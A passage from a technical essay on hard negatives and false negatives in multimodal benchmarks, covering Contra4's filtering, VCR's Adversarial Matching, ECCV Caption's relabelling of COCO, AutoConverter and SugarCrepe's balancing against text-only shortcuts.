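CREMA's lower score on similar negatives suggests that those items are harder, but it doesn't show that a model needs more of the inputs to answer them. Unlike the versions of *Visual7W*, the random and similar items in Contra4 differ in their questions as well as their inputs, because the language model writes a new question for each group. Similar scenes may lead to subtler questions, or to questions with more than one defensible answer, and either would lower scores even for a model that uses only one input.

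Only a run with some of the inputs removed can settle this, and Panagopoulou and colleagues do not report one. Their caption baseline replaces every input with text but removes none, so it can't settle this either.

Leaving out only one input is not enough in such a run. Suppose a solver can check each input on its own, as with "Which scene takes place outdoors?", and receives only k of the N inputs. The target is among those k inputs with probability k/N, and the solver then finds it. Otherwise, the solver rules out the inputs it has and guesses among the N − k missing ones, which finds the target in another 1/N of all cases. Its total score is therefore (k + 1)/N, which is 1 when only one input is missing.

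| Inputs the solver receives | Item with 2 inputs | Item with 3 inputs | Item with 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| One | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Two | – | 100% | 75% |
| Three | – | – | 100% |

With one input missing, the solver still scores 100%, because if none of the visible inputs fits, the missing one must be the answer. A more useful test shows the model only one input and repeats the run for each input. On a task with four inputs, a score near 50% would mean the model can usually judge an input on its own, while a score near 25% would mean it can't, provided it does well with all four.

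This test would also check the ranking's premise that similar negatives force a comparison. If they do, a model with one input should do worse on the similar items than on the random ones. Another run would withhold the inputs, so that the model is told only which option is the recording and which is the photograph. This would show whether questions about noise give away the modality of the answer.

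When Wang and colleagues removed the context from XModBench, accuracy was 25.1%, and it ranged from 24.3% to 25.7% across the six arrangements. This option-only baseline is the right test for a matching task, but it is informative only if the model was capable enough. PandaGPT, an older open model, scored 24.7% even with every input.

Even when the options contain no clues to the answer, a second modality may add very little. Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini models both the sound and the picture, with the options in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.0% with the sound, 88.6% with the picture and 89.8% with both. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding the sound to the picture lowered the score from 85.2% to 79.8%. The distractors are often hard, but the sound and the picture contain much the same information, so a model with the picture gains almost nothing from the sound. XModBench was designed to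 check whether a model gives the same answer in different modalities, so this isn't a flaw in the benchmark. However, the results show that hard distractors alone can't make a model combine two sources of information.

### Comparing inputs without combining them

Panagopoulou and colleagues describe the Contra4 task as understanding each modality in isolation and then selecting the input that best fits the question. They regard this as a step that comes before combining information, and they don't claim that Contra4 requires a model to combine it. A high score would therefore be evidence that a model can compare modalities, but weak evidence that it can answer a question whose answer is partly in a video and partly in an audio recording.

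The comparison can also be quite simple: a system could score each input separately for how well it fits the question and choose the one with the highest score. Dutta and Kanungo's results suggest that this can work well even with hard negatives. Gemini Embedding 2 scored each photograph separately by its cosine similarity to the query, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all 25 photographs in one prompt and could compare them directly. Gemini Embedding 2 put the correct photograph first for 80.4% of the queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 79.6% and GPT-4.1 for 78.9%, where chance is 4%. The differences between the models are not statistically significant.

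Gemini Embedding 2 found 88 photographs that GPT-4.1 missed, and GPT-4.1 found 73 that Gemini Embedding 2 missed. Seeing all the candidates together may therefore help with some queries, while the long list of images may cause mistakes on others. A system did not need to see the candidates together to get a high score, however. Dutta and Kanungo did not run the same queries with random candidates, so their results don't show how much difficulty the ranking added.

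Some Contra4 questions can't be answered by scoring each input separately. One example that Panagopoulou and colleagues gave their question writer is "Which scene is most different from the other three?" The answer depends on how the scenes compare, so a model given only one input can't beat chance unless it has learned what the others are likely to contain. Benchmark builders who want to force a comparison could use more questions of this type and report scores on them separately from scores on questions about a property of each individual scene.

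A language model wrote every Contra4 question from captions, so no question should need a detail that the captions leave out. A system that wrote perfect captions and then discarded the original files could answer every question. Such questions may be enough to test whether a model can find the relevant source, but they are a poor test of anything people find hard to put into words, such as the exact path of a moving sound.

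*STAR-Bench*, an audio benchmark, checks for this by having models answer from captions instead of the sound. This lowered accuracy only slightly on earlier audio benchmarks, but on STAR-Bench it lowered accuracy by 31.5% for questions about the order of events and by 35.2% for questions about space. To capture details that captions miss, a builder using a ranked list would have to rank the recordings themselves and write the questions after listening to them.

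## Keeping hard negatives wrong

The more similar a distractor is to the target, the more likely it is to be correct as well, so continually raising the similarity will eventually fill the test with false negatives. The WordNet threshold that Chao and colleagues used catches only some of them. To find false negatives, later benchmark builders have used paraphrase-detection models, groups of language models that have to agree on the answer, and people.

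### How false negatives pass for difficulty

Suppose one distractor is also correct in a fifth of the items, and a model that can solve such an item picks either correct option with equal probability. A model that can solve every item then scores 90% instead of 100%. A model that can solve half the items and picks at random among four options on the rest scores 57.5% instead of 62.5%, and one that always picks at random still scores 25%. The best models lose the most, and the lower scores look the same as those from a harder test.

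*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoConverter, a group of GPT-4o agents that turn open-ended questions about images into four-option ones. Some agents propose distractors based on typical mistakes, such as misreading the image or confusing two concepts. A reviewer criticises the proposals, and a selector picks the three hardest. A checker then rates from 1 to 5 how likely it is that only one option is correct. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

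When Zhang and colleagues left out the refiner, the average accuracy of four small open models on questions from MMMU fell from 40.7% to 37.8%. The checker's average rating also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28, so at least part of the extra difficulty probably came from items with more than one correct answer. A builder who looked only at accuracy would miss this and prefer the version without the refiner.

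People who have all the inputs can usually tell a hard item from one with a false negative. They agree with the answer key on a hard item, but their answers split when the item has a false negative.

### Unlabelled matches in image-caption retrieval

False negatives can be very common near the top of a similarity ranking. In the usual retrieval test on COCO, each caption has one correct photograph among 5,000, the one its writer saw. All the others count as wrong, although nobody checked whether the caption fits them too. A caption about a man swinging a tennis racket fits many photographs.

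In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) took 1,332 captions and 1,261 photographs from this test and collected five retrieval models' top five results for each. Crowd workers judged 43,200 pairs, including some controls, and accepted 21,995 as full or partial matches. Even if the accepted pairs include every match that COCO already records, more than a third of the other pairs they judged were false negatives. After Chun and colleagues added matches from an earlier study, the average caption had 8.5 correct photographs instead of one, and the average photograph had 17.9 correct captions instead of five.

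The corrections changed the scores greatly. The table gives the share of queries for which a model's first result was correct, averaged over searches for photographs and searches for captions. The corrected figures use the sampled queries and the same gallery.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.1% | 91.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 46.4% | 72.2% |
| PCME | 39.5% | 78.7% |

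Almost half of CLIP's apparent errors disappeared. PCME, a model that allows a caption to match several images, went from seven points behind CLIP to more than six points ahead. Among the 25 models that Chun and colleagues tested, roughly one in six pairs switched order in the ranking.

Some of PCME's gain may come from how Chun and colleagues found the missing matches. This version of PCME was one of the five models used to select candidates, so workers had a chance to approve its top results. The five included a smaller CLIP model but not the larger one, so any match that only the larger model retrieved still counts as an error. Chun and colleagues used several models of different designs because they found that changing the models used to select candidates could change the ranking.

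False negatives can also mislead a model during training. Chun and colleagues trained one copy of a retrieval model on the hardest negatives and another on slightly easier ones. The copy trained on the hardest negatives did better on the original labels (36.9% against 36.0%) but slightly worse on the corrected ones (73.7% against 74.0%). The differences are small, but they are what we would expect if many of the hardest negatives were really matches.

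Dutta and Kanungo probably counted some suitable photographs as errors too, because their negatives also came from the top of a ranking. The human check of composed image retrieval found the same problem.

### Adversarial Matching

A builder can also try to avoid false negatives when choosing the distractors, instead of correcting them afterwards. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) did this for Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a dataset of about 290,000 questions about stills from films. A typical question asks why one person is pointing at another. Crowd workers wrote each question, its correct answer and a rationale for that answer, but no wrong answers. Every distractor is the correct answer to another question, with its references to people and objects changed to match the new picture.

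The method for choosing them, Adversarial Matching, gives a weight to every combination of a question and another question's answer:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

Here qᵢ is a question, rᵢ is its correct answer, and rⱼ is the candidate distractor. P_rel is the estimated probability that rⱼ is a valid answer to qᵢ. BERT, an early language model, estimates it after Zellers and colleagues trained it to distinguish real answers from random ones. P_sim is the estimated probability that rⱼ and rᵢ mean the same thing, or that one implies the other. One-way implication counts because "a vehicle" is correct wherever "a locomotive" is.

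The first term favours candidates that suit the question. The second is zero for unrelated answers and becomes more negative as their meanings converge. λ sets the weight of this penalty. A question's own answer has a P_sim of almost 1 with itself, so the penalty also makes the method unlikely to select it as a distractor.

Zellers and colleagues choose distractors by maximum-weight bipartite matching, which finds the assignment with the highest total weight that gives every question one answer and uses every answer once. They run it three times, so each answer is the target once and a distractor three times. When an answer appears as an option, it is therefore correct exactly 25% of the time, which enforces the neutrality that Chao and colleagues had asked for. If each question simply received the candidate with the highest weight, a vague answer such as "She is happy" would keep appearing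 as a distractor because it suits many questions, and models could learn to reject it.

In the second and third rounds, P_sim is the candidate's highest similarity to the correct answer or any distractor already chosen. This prevents a question from getting two distractors that are identical or mean the same thing.

Comparing every answer with every question would take too much computation, so Zellers and colleagues divided the data into groups of about 3,000. They grouped answers by the gender of their pronouns, because otherwise a model could rule out answers containing "he" whenever the question was about a woman.

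### One assignment by hand

Consider four invented questions:

- Why is Ann running? She is late for her train.
- Why is Beth in a hurry? She is about to miss her train.
- Why is Carol shouting? Someone has taken her bag.
- Why is Dana upset? Her son is ill.

The invented values of P_rel are as follows:

| Question about | Ann's answer | Beth's answer | Carol's answer | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
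| Ann (running) | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Beth (in a hurry) | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Carol (shouting) | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.6 |
| Dana (upset) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |

Suppose that P_sim is 0.99 for the two answers about trains and 0 for every other pair. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the penalty for giving Ann's question Beth's answer, or the reverse, is 0.1 × log 0.01 = −0.461. There are nine ways to assign the answers so that no question gets its own. These three are the most instructive:

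| Assignment | Sum of log P_rel | Penalty | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Beth swap answers; Carol and Dana swap answers | −0.945 | −0.921 | −1.866 |
| Ann gets Beth's answer, Beth gets Dana's, Dana gets Carol's, Carol gets Ann's | −1.196 | −0.461 | −1.657 |
| Ann and Carol swap answers; Beth and Dana swap answers | −1.447 | 0 | −1.447 |

The first assignment is the best of the nine on relevance alone, but it creates two false negatives. One is "She is about to miss her train", which would count as a wrong explanation of why Ann is running. The penalty makes the third assignment the best, and Ann's distractor becomes "Someone has taken her bag", a plausible reason to run that doesn't mean the same as the correct answer.

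With only four questions, three rounds would give each question all the other answers, including the paraphrase. The method therefore needs a pool much larger than the number of distractors per question.

The P_sim penalty compares only the wording of two answers, so it can't detect whether someone really has taken Ann's bag. If the image shows a thief as well as a departing train, both answers are defensible even though they mean different things.

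### Setting λ

Zellers and colleagues relied on people to catch such problems. They had crowd workers answer 100 items for each value of λ they considered. They wanted people to score above 90% while the items remained hard for the relevance model, and chose a λ of 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales. A higher λ would have made the test easier for both people and models. A score of 90% on 100 items has a margin of error of about six points, so the choice of λ is rough.

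The chosen penalty is mild. With λ = 0.1, it effectively multiplies a candidate's relevance by 0.93 when P_sim is 0.5, by 0.79 when it is 0.9 and by 0.63 when it is 0.99. A very relevant paraphrase of the correct answer could still be chosen over a candidate that barely suits the question. This may have caused few problems in VCR because its answers average more than seven words and almost all of them are unique, which should make close paraphrases rare.

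### What the matching blocked and what it left

The table gives test scores for both of VCR's tasks. When a model chooses a rationale, it also receives the correct answer to the question. R2C is a model that Zellers and colleagues built for the dataset.

| Inputs | Choosing the answer | Choosing the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Options only, BERT | 27.7% | 26.2% |
| Question and options, BERT | 53.9% | 64.5% |
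| Image, question and options, R2C | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| Image, question and options, people | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The matching almost eliminated the option-only shortcut. In four video datasets where people wrote the wrong answers, as was traditional, BERT scored between 33.8% and 45.8% from the options alone, compared with 20% by chance.

VCR's adversarial matching left a large shortcut through the question. BERT scored more than twice the chance level without the picture. R2C used the picture and scored only 11.2 points higher on answers and 2.8 points higher on rationales. The picture also provided a shortcut, since R2C scored 48.3% on the validation answers without the question. By the elimination formula, the distractors behaved as if about 40% of them fitted the question and about half fitted the picture. The relevance model did not take the picture as input,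 so it could not favour distractors that fitted the picture.

Zellers and colleagues suspect that the similarity penalty, which keeps distractors wrong, is partly responsible for the text shortcut. The penalty makes the four options differ in meaning, so one rationale is likely to sound like a better justification than the others, which may help a model eliminate the distractors.

The human scores are based on majority votes among five workers on 200 questions. The majority answer differed from the answer key on 18 of them, and some of those differences may be due to false negatives that the matching did not remove.

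Later work traced part of the text shortcut to repeated tags, such as "person1", which VCR uses to refer to people. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that the correct option shared the most tags with the question in 67.8% of the answer items. A model could therefore find the right answer by matching tags, without using the picture. The procedure that changed the tags in the distractors probably contributed, because it sometimes picked a person at random from the picture.

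Ye and Kovashka tested whether models relied on this by replacing the tags in correct answers with pronouns and putting the question's tag into the distractors. On 16,154 questions about one person, four models' accuracy fell by 3.7 to 6.6 points, although the meaning of the correct answers had hardly changed. Some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar wording.

When a model has to choose a rationale, the correct answer is a strong clue. In *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022), Li, Guo and colleagues removed the question and left only the correct answer, and three models chose rationales almost as well as before. Researchers still use this task, and the prompt in *MMCOMET* (2026) warns vision-language models against choosing a rationale merely because it sounds plausible.

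In *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Zou, Jia and Bao (2025) built a smaller test from items whose questions share no words with their correct answers, and evened out how often certain words appear in the answers. Five older models chose the correct answer for 30.3% to 40.4% of these items, compared with 63.8% to 72.2% on ordinary VCR. That drop overstates the effect of the shortcuts, because the models were trained on only 10,000 items for the new test and about 213,000 for the ordinary one. A similar cut in training data had lowered BERT's score without the picture from 53.8% to 39.9%.

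### Three models and every ordering

Contra4 needs a different safeguard because its builders choose the inputs before they write the question. Whether a distractor is wrong depends on that question, so comparing the captions in advance cannot settle it. Panagopoulou and colleagues instead check each finished item by giving the question and captions to three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-medium) and comparing their choices with the answer Llama gave when the item was written.

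This filter has four versions. The loosest keeps an item if a majority of the three models give the original answer, and a stricter one requires all three to do so. The other two apply the same rules to every possible order of the options. Under the strictest version, all three models must give the original answer in every order, which requires 6 matching answers for an item with two inputs (2 orders × 3 models), 18 for one with three inputs, and 72 for one with four.

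Reordering the options helps to find false negatives. If two inputs fit the question equally well, a model may prefer whichever comes first. Three models with this bias would all give the same answer to a faulty item if the order stayed fixed, but they would change their answer when the two inputs were swapped.

People inspected 120 training items for each version, 60 with random negatives and 60 with similar ones. In the table, "correct" means the recorded answer was right, and "several" means more than one input fitted the question.

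| Filter | Items kept | Discarded | Correct, random | Correct, similar | Several, random | Several, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515,000 | – | 53.3% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 21.7% |
| Majority | 378,000 | 27% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| Unanimous | 256,000 | 50% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Majority, every order | 278,000 | 46% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimous, every order | 174,000 | 66% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

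Fewer than half of the unfiltered items were sound. Some had several right answers, nearly a fifth had none, and in others the recorded answer was probably a mistake. The strictest filter roughly doubled the share of sound items among those with similar negatives, bringing it close to the share among those with random negatives.

The samples are small. Before filtering, 13 of the 60 items with similar negatives and 9 of the 60 with random negatives had several right answers. The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap of four items could easily be chance. After the strictest filter, the counts were four and three. The true share of sound items with similar negatives could be from about 70% to 90%. Another table in the same paper gives the overall share before filtering as 39.5%, while these figures imply 46.7%. Both give 83.3% after the strictest filter.

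The improvement from 40.0% to 81.7% is far too large to be due to chance. But about one in six of the remaining items was faulty, so a test set still needs a manual review like the one Panagopoulou and colleagues gave theirs.

### What the filter throws away

If the inspected samples are representative, the strictest filter removed almost nine tenths of the faulty items but also about two fifths of the sound ones. On that assumption, about 240,000 of the original 515,000 items were sound, as were about 145,000 of the 174,000 that survived.

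The filter kept 46% of the items with two inputs, 21% of those with three, and only 7% of those with four, reducing that last group from 44,000 to about 3,000. This is partly because more inputs can be arranged in more orders, which gives the models more chances to make an error, even though errors are not independent. If they were independent and each answer to a sound item had a 99% chance of being right, the item would pass 94% of the time with two inputs but only 48% of the time with four.

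An item is dropped if any of three fairly small models gets it wrong even once, so the valid items lost this way are likely to be the harder ones. This is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to challenge stronger models.

The filter also favours questions that a model can answer by reasoning about text. Suppose an item asks which scene is quieter, and the captions are "A fire burns in a hearth" and "Snow falls on a street". A person who hears the fire crackling loudly and sees the silent street can answer easily. The language models have only the captions, which don't mention volume, so their answers may change with the order, in which case the filter removes the item. An item about the same files that asks which scene is warmer would pass the filter. Contra4 is already biased towards text because a language model wrote its questions from captions, and the filter adds to that bias.

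Agreement among the three models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Llama writes the question, supplies the recorded answer and is also one of the judges, so only two of the models provide an independent check. All three read the same captions, so if a caption omits a dog that is visible in the video, they can agree on the wrong answer in every order. The manual review can catch such errors in the test set, but it can't restore good items the filter has removed.

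These losses matter less for training. When Panagopoulou and colleagues trained OneLLM on data from each version of the filter, the model eventually reached similar accuracy with all of them. It needed the least data with the strictest version.

### Sending doubtful items to people

A builder can keep more of the hard items by having people review the questions that a model flags as doubtful, rather than discarding them. Zhang and colleagues did this with VMCBench, which they made by running AutoConverter on 9,450 questions from 20 datasets. Six doctoral students reviewed every question that the checker had rated below 5 and a sample of 1,101 that it had rated 5.

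| Checker's rating | Questions | Share that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

The ratings help decide which questions to check first, but even the lowest rating is wrong about half the time. Of the 1,299 questions rated below 5, about 920 were sound, and an automatic filter would have deleted them all. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend that future builders keep only questions rated 5, which avoids the review but again risks losing good questions.

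Most of the remaining errors are in questions that nobody checked. About 7,050 questions had the top rating and were not in the sample. At an error rate of 5%, roughly 350 of them are faulty, or 4% of the final 9,018. Better distractors would not fix most of these, because 59% of the errors the reviewers found and traced came from wrong answers in the original datasets.

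## When hard negatives create a new shortcut

The easiest way to get a hard negative is to edit the correct answer. Changing one word of a true caption gives a false one that closely resembles it, and the benchmark builder needs no pool of candidates to rank. But a person wrote the true caption to describe a photograph, and a program or another person then altered it to make the false one, so a model may be able to recognise the edited caption without looking at the photograph.

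Benchmarks of compositional understanding test whether a model knows how the parts of a scene fit together, for example whether a photograph shows a girl in white facing a man in black or a girl in black facing a man in white. In many of them, the model gets an image and has to pick the true caption over false ones made by editing it. Three of these, ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, create the false captions by fixed rules, such as replacing a word, swapping two words, inserting "not" or shuffling the word order.

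Some hard-negative captions describe absurd scenes, such as "The grass is eating the horse" in ARO. Others are ungrammatical, such as "Books the looking at people are". Edits that add words make the false caption longer than the true one. A model may be able to use these differences to reject the false caption without looking at the image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in benchmarks where a model picks the right image for a caption. If the right image is a photograph and the wrong one comes from an image generator, a model can choose the photograph without reading the caption.

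Length can also give away the answer when the correct option is longer, and recent models still benefit from this cue. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 306 questions about medical images in which the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite distractors to reduce the difference. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Models chose the rewritten distractors 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often. Some of the fall may have occurred because more detailed distractors can also be more convincing.

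### Text-only models against CLIP

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well text-only models could distinguish the original captions from the edited ones. The two models were Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each picked the caption it scored higher. For comparison, 17 versions of CLIP chose between the same captions with the image.

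| Task | Vera | Grammar checker | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
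| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

The tasks offer different numbers of captions, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Vera, a text-only model, beat every CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks, and no text-only model did so on the tenth. The CLIP models evidently made little use of these text cues, or they would have scored higher. A model trained on similar edits might learn to use them.

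### The SugarCrepe repair

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, from captions in the COCO image collection. They worked in three stages:

1. **Rewriting.** ChatGPT edits each caption by replacing, swapping or adding an object or attribute, or by replacing a relation. The prompt requires a fluent sentence that makes sense and describes a different scene.
2. **Checking by people.** Reviewers compare each edited caption with the image and remove false negatives. If "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl", for example, the new caption may still be true.
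3. **Balancing.** A program discards items until neither text-only model can tell which caption is true.

The first stage makes the false captions more natural. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older rules swapped two nouns, which gave a caption about a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT wrote one about an elephant standing behind a fence and looking at a woman. In a comparison of 100 captions with swapped words, a human rater found ChatGPT's version more sensible in 68 cases and the older version more sensible in four. Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffled captions, which are rarely fluent, and negated ones, because the word "not" makes them easy to spot.

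In the third stage, Hsieh and colleagues calculate two score gaps for each item, one from each text-only model. Each gap is the model's score for the true caption minus its score for the false one. The two gaps are the item's coordinates on a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The researchers divide this square into a 100 by 100 grid and pair each cell with the one opposite it across the centre, where both gaps have the reverse sign. They then randomly discard items from the fuller cell in each pair until both cells hold the same number.

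Suppose 30 items have a Vera gap of about +0.03 and a grammar gap of about −0.05, while another 12 have gaps of −0.03 and +0.05. The program keeps 12 from each group. Vera scores the true caption higher in the first 12 and the false one higher in the other 12, and the grammar checker does the opposite, so each is right half the time.

Balancing both gaps together also prevents a solver from succeeding by combining them. If a solver subtracts caption B's scores from caption A's and gets +0.03 and −0.05, either A is true and the item comes from the first cell, or B is true and it comes from the opposite cell. Both cells contain the same number of items, so the two gaps don't help the solver choose between the captions.

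On the final 7,512 items, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on each of the seven kinds of edit, and the grammar checker scored 50.0% on all of them. The balancing forces this result, so it is not evidence that other text-only models will fail too.

Balancing also removes items from the benchmark. If a text-only model prefers the true caption in a share *s* of the items, a balanced set can keep at most 2(1 − *s*) of them, which is 60% when *s* is 70% but only 20% when *s* is 90%. More natural captions at the first stage therefore leave a larger benchmark after the third.

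### What models learn from hard negatives

Before SugarCrepe, NegCLIP had seemed to greatly improve compositional understanding. It adds edited captions to CLIP's training data and trains the model to score them below the true caption. Hsieh and colleagues tested it on SugarCrepe and on a set of items they made from COCO captions using the older rules. Both tests offered two captions per image. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on COCO with fine-tuning that included hard negatives.

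| Hard negatives in training | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With hard negatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | Older rules, replaced words | 77.1% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Replaced words | SugarCrepe, replaced words | 84.8% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Swapped words | Older rules, swapped words | 68.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Swapped words | SugarCrepe, swapped words | 70.8% | 76.2% | 99.5% |
| Negation | Older rules, negation | 61.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
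| Negation | SugarCrepe, added words | 85.6% | 85.8% | 99.0% |

The gains on SugarCrepe are much smaller, and its higher starting scores explain only a little of the difference. Training on swapped words closed 82% of the gap between model and human scores on the older test, but only 19% on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to recognise the marks left by the editing rules. The gains may also be smaller because SugarCrepe's negatives were less familiar to the models, since the same program wrote the negatives for training and for the older test.

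Hard negatives can still teach something that transfers to other tests. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) trained several vision-language models on millions of automatically generated true and false captions. One of them, ViLBERT, improved from 48.3% to 66.4% on a human-written test of the same caption types. On VALSE, a separate benchmark of edited captions that covers skills such as counting, its score rose only from 48.8% to 53.0%, where chance is 50%. Another model, VisualBERT, gained about three points on ordinary questions about images after further training on such questions.

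*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tested CLIP models on captions that had been edited but were still true. Fine-tuning on hard negatives made the models more likely to treat these harmless edits as if they mattered, especially edits of the same kind as those in training. It also lowered the models' scores for the original, correct captions.

### The 2025 audit

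Udandarao and colleagues examined 17 compositional benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, and tested several of them with new text-only baselines. One was Llama 2 13B, a general language model, which chose the caption it assigned the higher probability. Another was a captioning model they trained on images and captions but tested on captions alone. They also fine-tuned a copy of this model on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions. In the table, only CLIP receives the image, and chance accuracy is 50%.

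| SugarCrepe edit | CLIP | Llama, total likelihood | Llama, likelihood per token | Caption model | Caption model, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 70.8% | 74.0% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
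| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% |

The caption model fine-tuned on COCO averaged 82.4% without the images, 9.5 points more than a fairly small CLIP model with them. Even the best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues had tested did no better, averaging about 81.9% over the same seven kinds of edit.

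The shortcut is strongest where the edit adds words. A language model computes a caption's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). Each probability is below one, so the longer, edited caption usually gets a lower likelihood. Llama therefore scored above 90% on both kinds of addition.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this advantage, but it also lowered Llama's score on added objects to 16.3%, far below chance. A solver that always chose the caption with the lower likelihood per token would have scored 83.7%. An auditor should treat scores well below 50% on a two-option test as signs of a shortcut and not let them cancel out high scores in an average.

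Length can't be the whole explanation, because the caption model also used likelihood per token and still got almost every addition right. The added captions were probably easy to identify because people rarely write captions like them. The prompt for adding attributes had ChatGPT choose one that was "plausible but uncommon", and one of its examples for adding objects put a squirrel next to an elephant under a tree.

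CLIP remained well ahead of every blind model when the hard negative replaced an object. "A woman is in a kitchen making pizzas" is as natural as the same sentence about a man, so a blind model has little basis for choosing between them. A single average for SugarCrepe hides this difference between kinds of edit.

The audit found similar results on two older benchmarks. On VL-CheckList, the best blind model averaged 79.2% and CLIP averaged 71.6%. On VALSE, the best blind model scored 65.4% and CLIP scored 64.0%. The VALSE result is weaker evidence because the blind score is the best of six.

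### Why balancing against one model is not enough

SugarCrepe's grammar checker is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to recognise acceptable sentences. Udandarao and colleagues reran it, along with two related models trained for other tasks and a larger language model, Flan-T5-XL.

| Text-only model | Added object | Replaced relation | Average of all seven edits |
|---|---|---|---|
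| SugarCrepe's grammar checker | 46.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| DistilBERT trained on MRPC | 88.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| DistilBERT trained on QQP | 96.6% | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

Balancing removes the link between the correct answer and one model's scores, but it removes other cues only to the extent that they are related to those scores. Suppose a builder has 200 items, and a grammar checker scores the true caption higher in 140 of them. The true caption is also the shorter one in 90% of the items, whichever caption the checker scores higher. The builder balances the set by keeping 60 items where the checker is right and 60 where it is wrong. The checker's accuracy is now 50%, but a solver that always picks the shorter caption is still right on 108 of the 120 items, or 90%.

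The builder could also balance length, and then Flan-T5-XL scores, but balancing each new cue would remove more items. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their two measures may not cover every cue a model could use.

Filtering out every item that blind models get right can push their scores below chance, as it did with B-Clean. Wang and colleagues used filters and repairs to build MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 medical questions with fewer shortcuts. Without the images, their models scored 5.21% on it, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

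### The central option

Even when every option reads naturally, the options together can reveal the target if the builder made each distractor by editing the target. For example, the target might be "red car on the left", with three distractors that each change one attribute. The table shows how many of the three attributes (colour, vehicle and position) each option shares with the others.

| Option | Shared with the red car on the left | Shared with the other distractors | Total |
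|---|---|---|---|
| Red car on the left (target) | – | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Blue car on the left | 2 | 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Red bus on the left | 2 | 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Red car on the right | 2 | 1 + 1 | 4 |

A model can find the target without the image by choosing the option that overlaps most with the others, or by taking the most common value of each attribute, which gives "red", "car" and "left". *Generating Adequate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) has a similar example from a reading test. The question is when ethics should apply, and the correct answer is when someone makes "an economic decision". The distractors are "an economic request", "an economic proposition" and "a political decision". "Economic" and "decision" are each the most common word in their position, and only the correct answer has both.

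Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) found this cue while building *TemporalBench*, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions on short actions in videos. People wrote detailed captions, and language models edited them to make incorrect ones, for example by changing the number of slices someone cuts from a piece of ginger. Given four captions and no video, GPT-4o chose the correct one 83.3% of the time.

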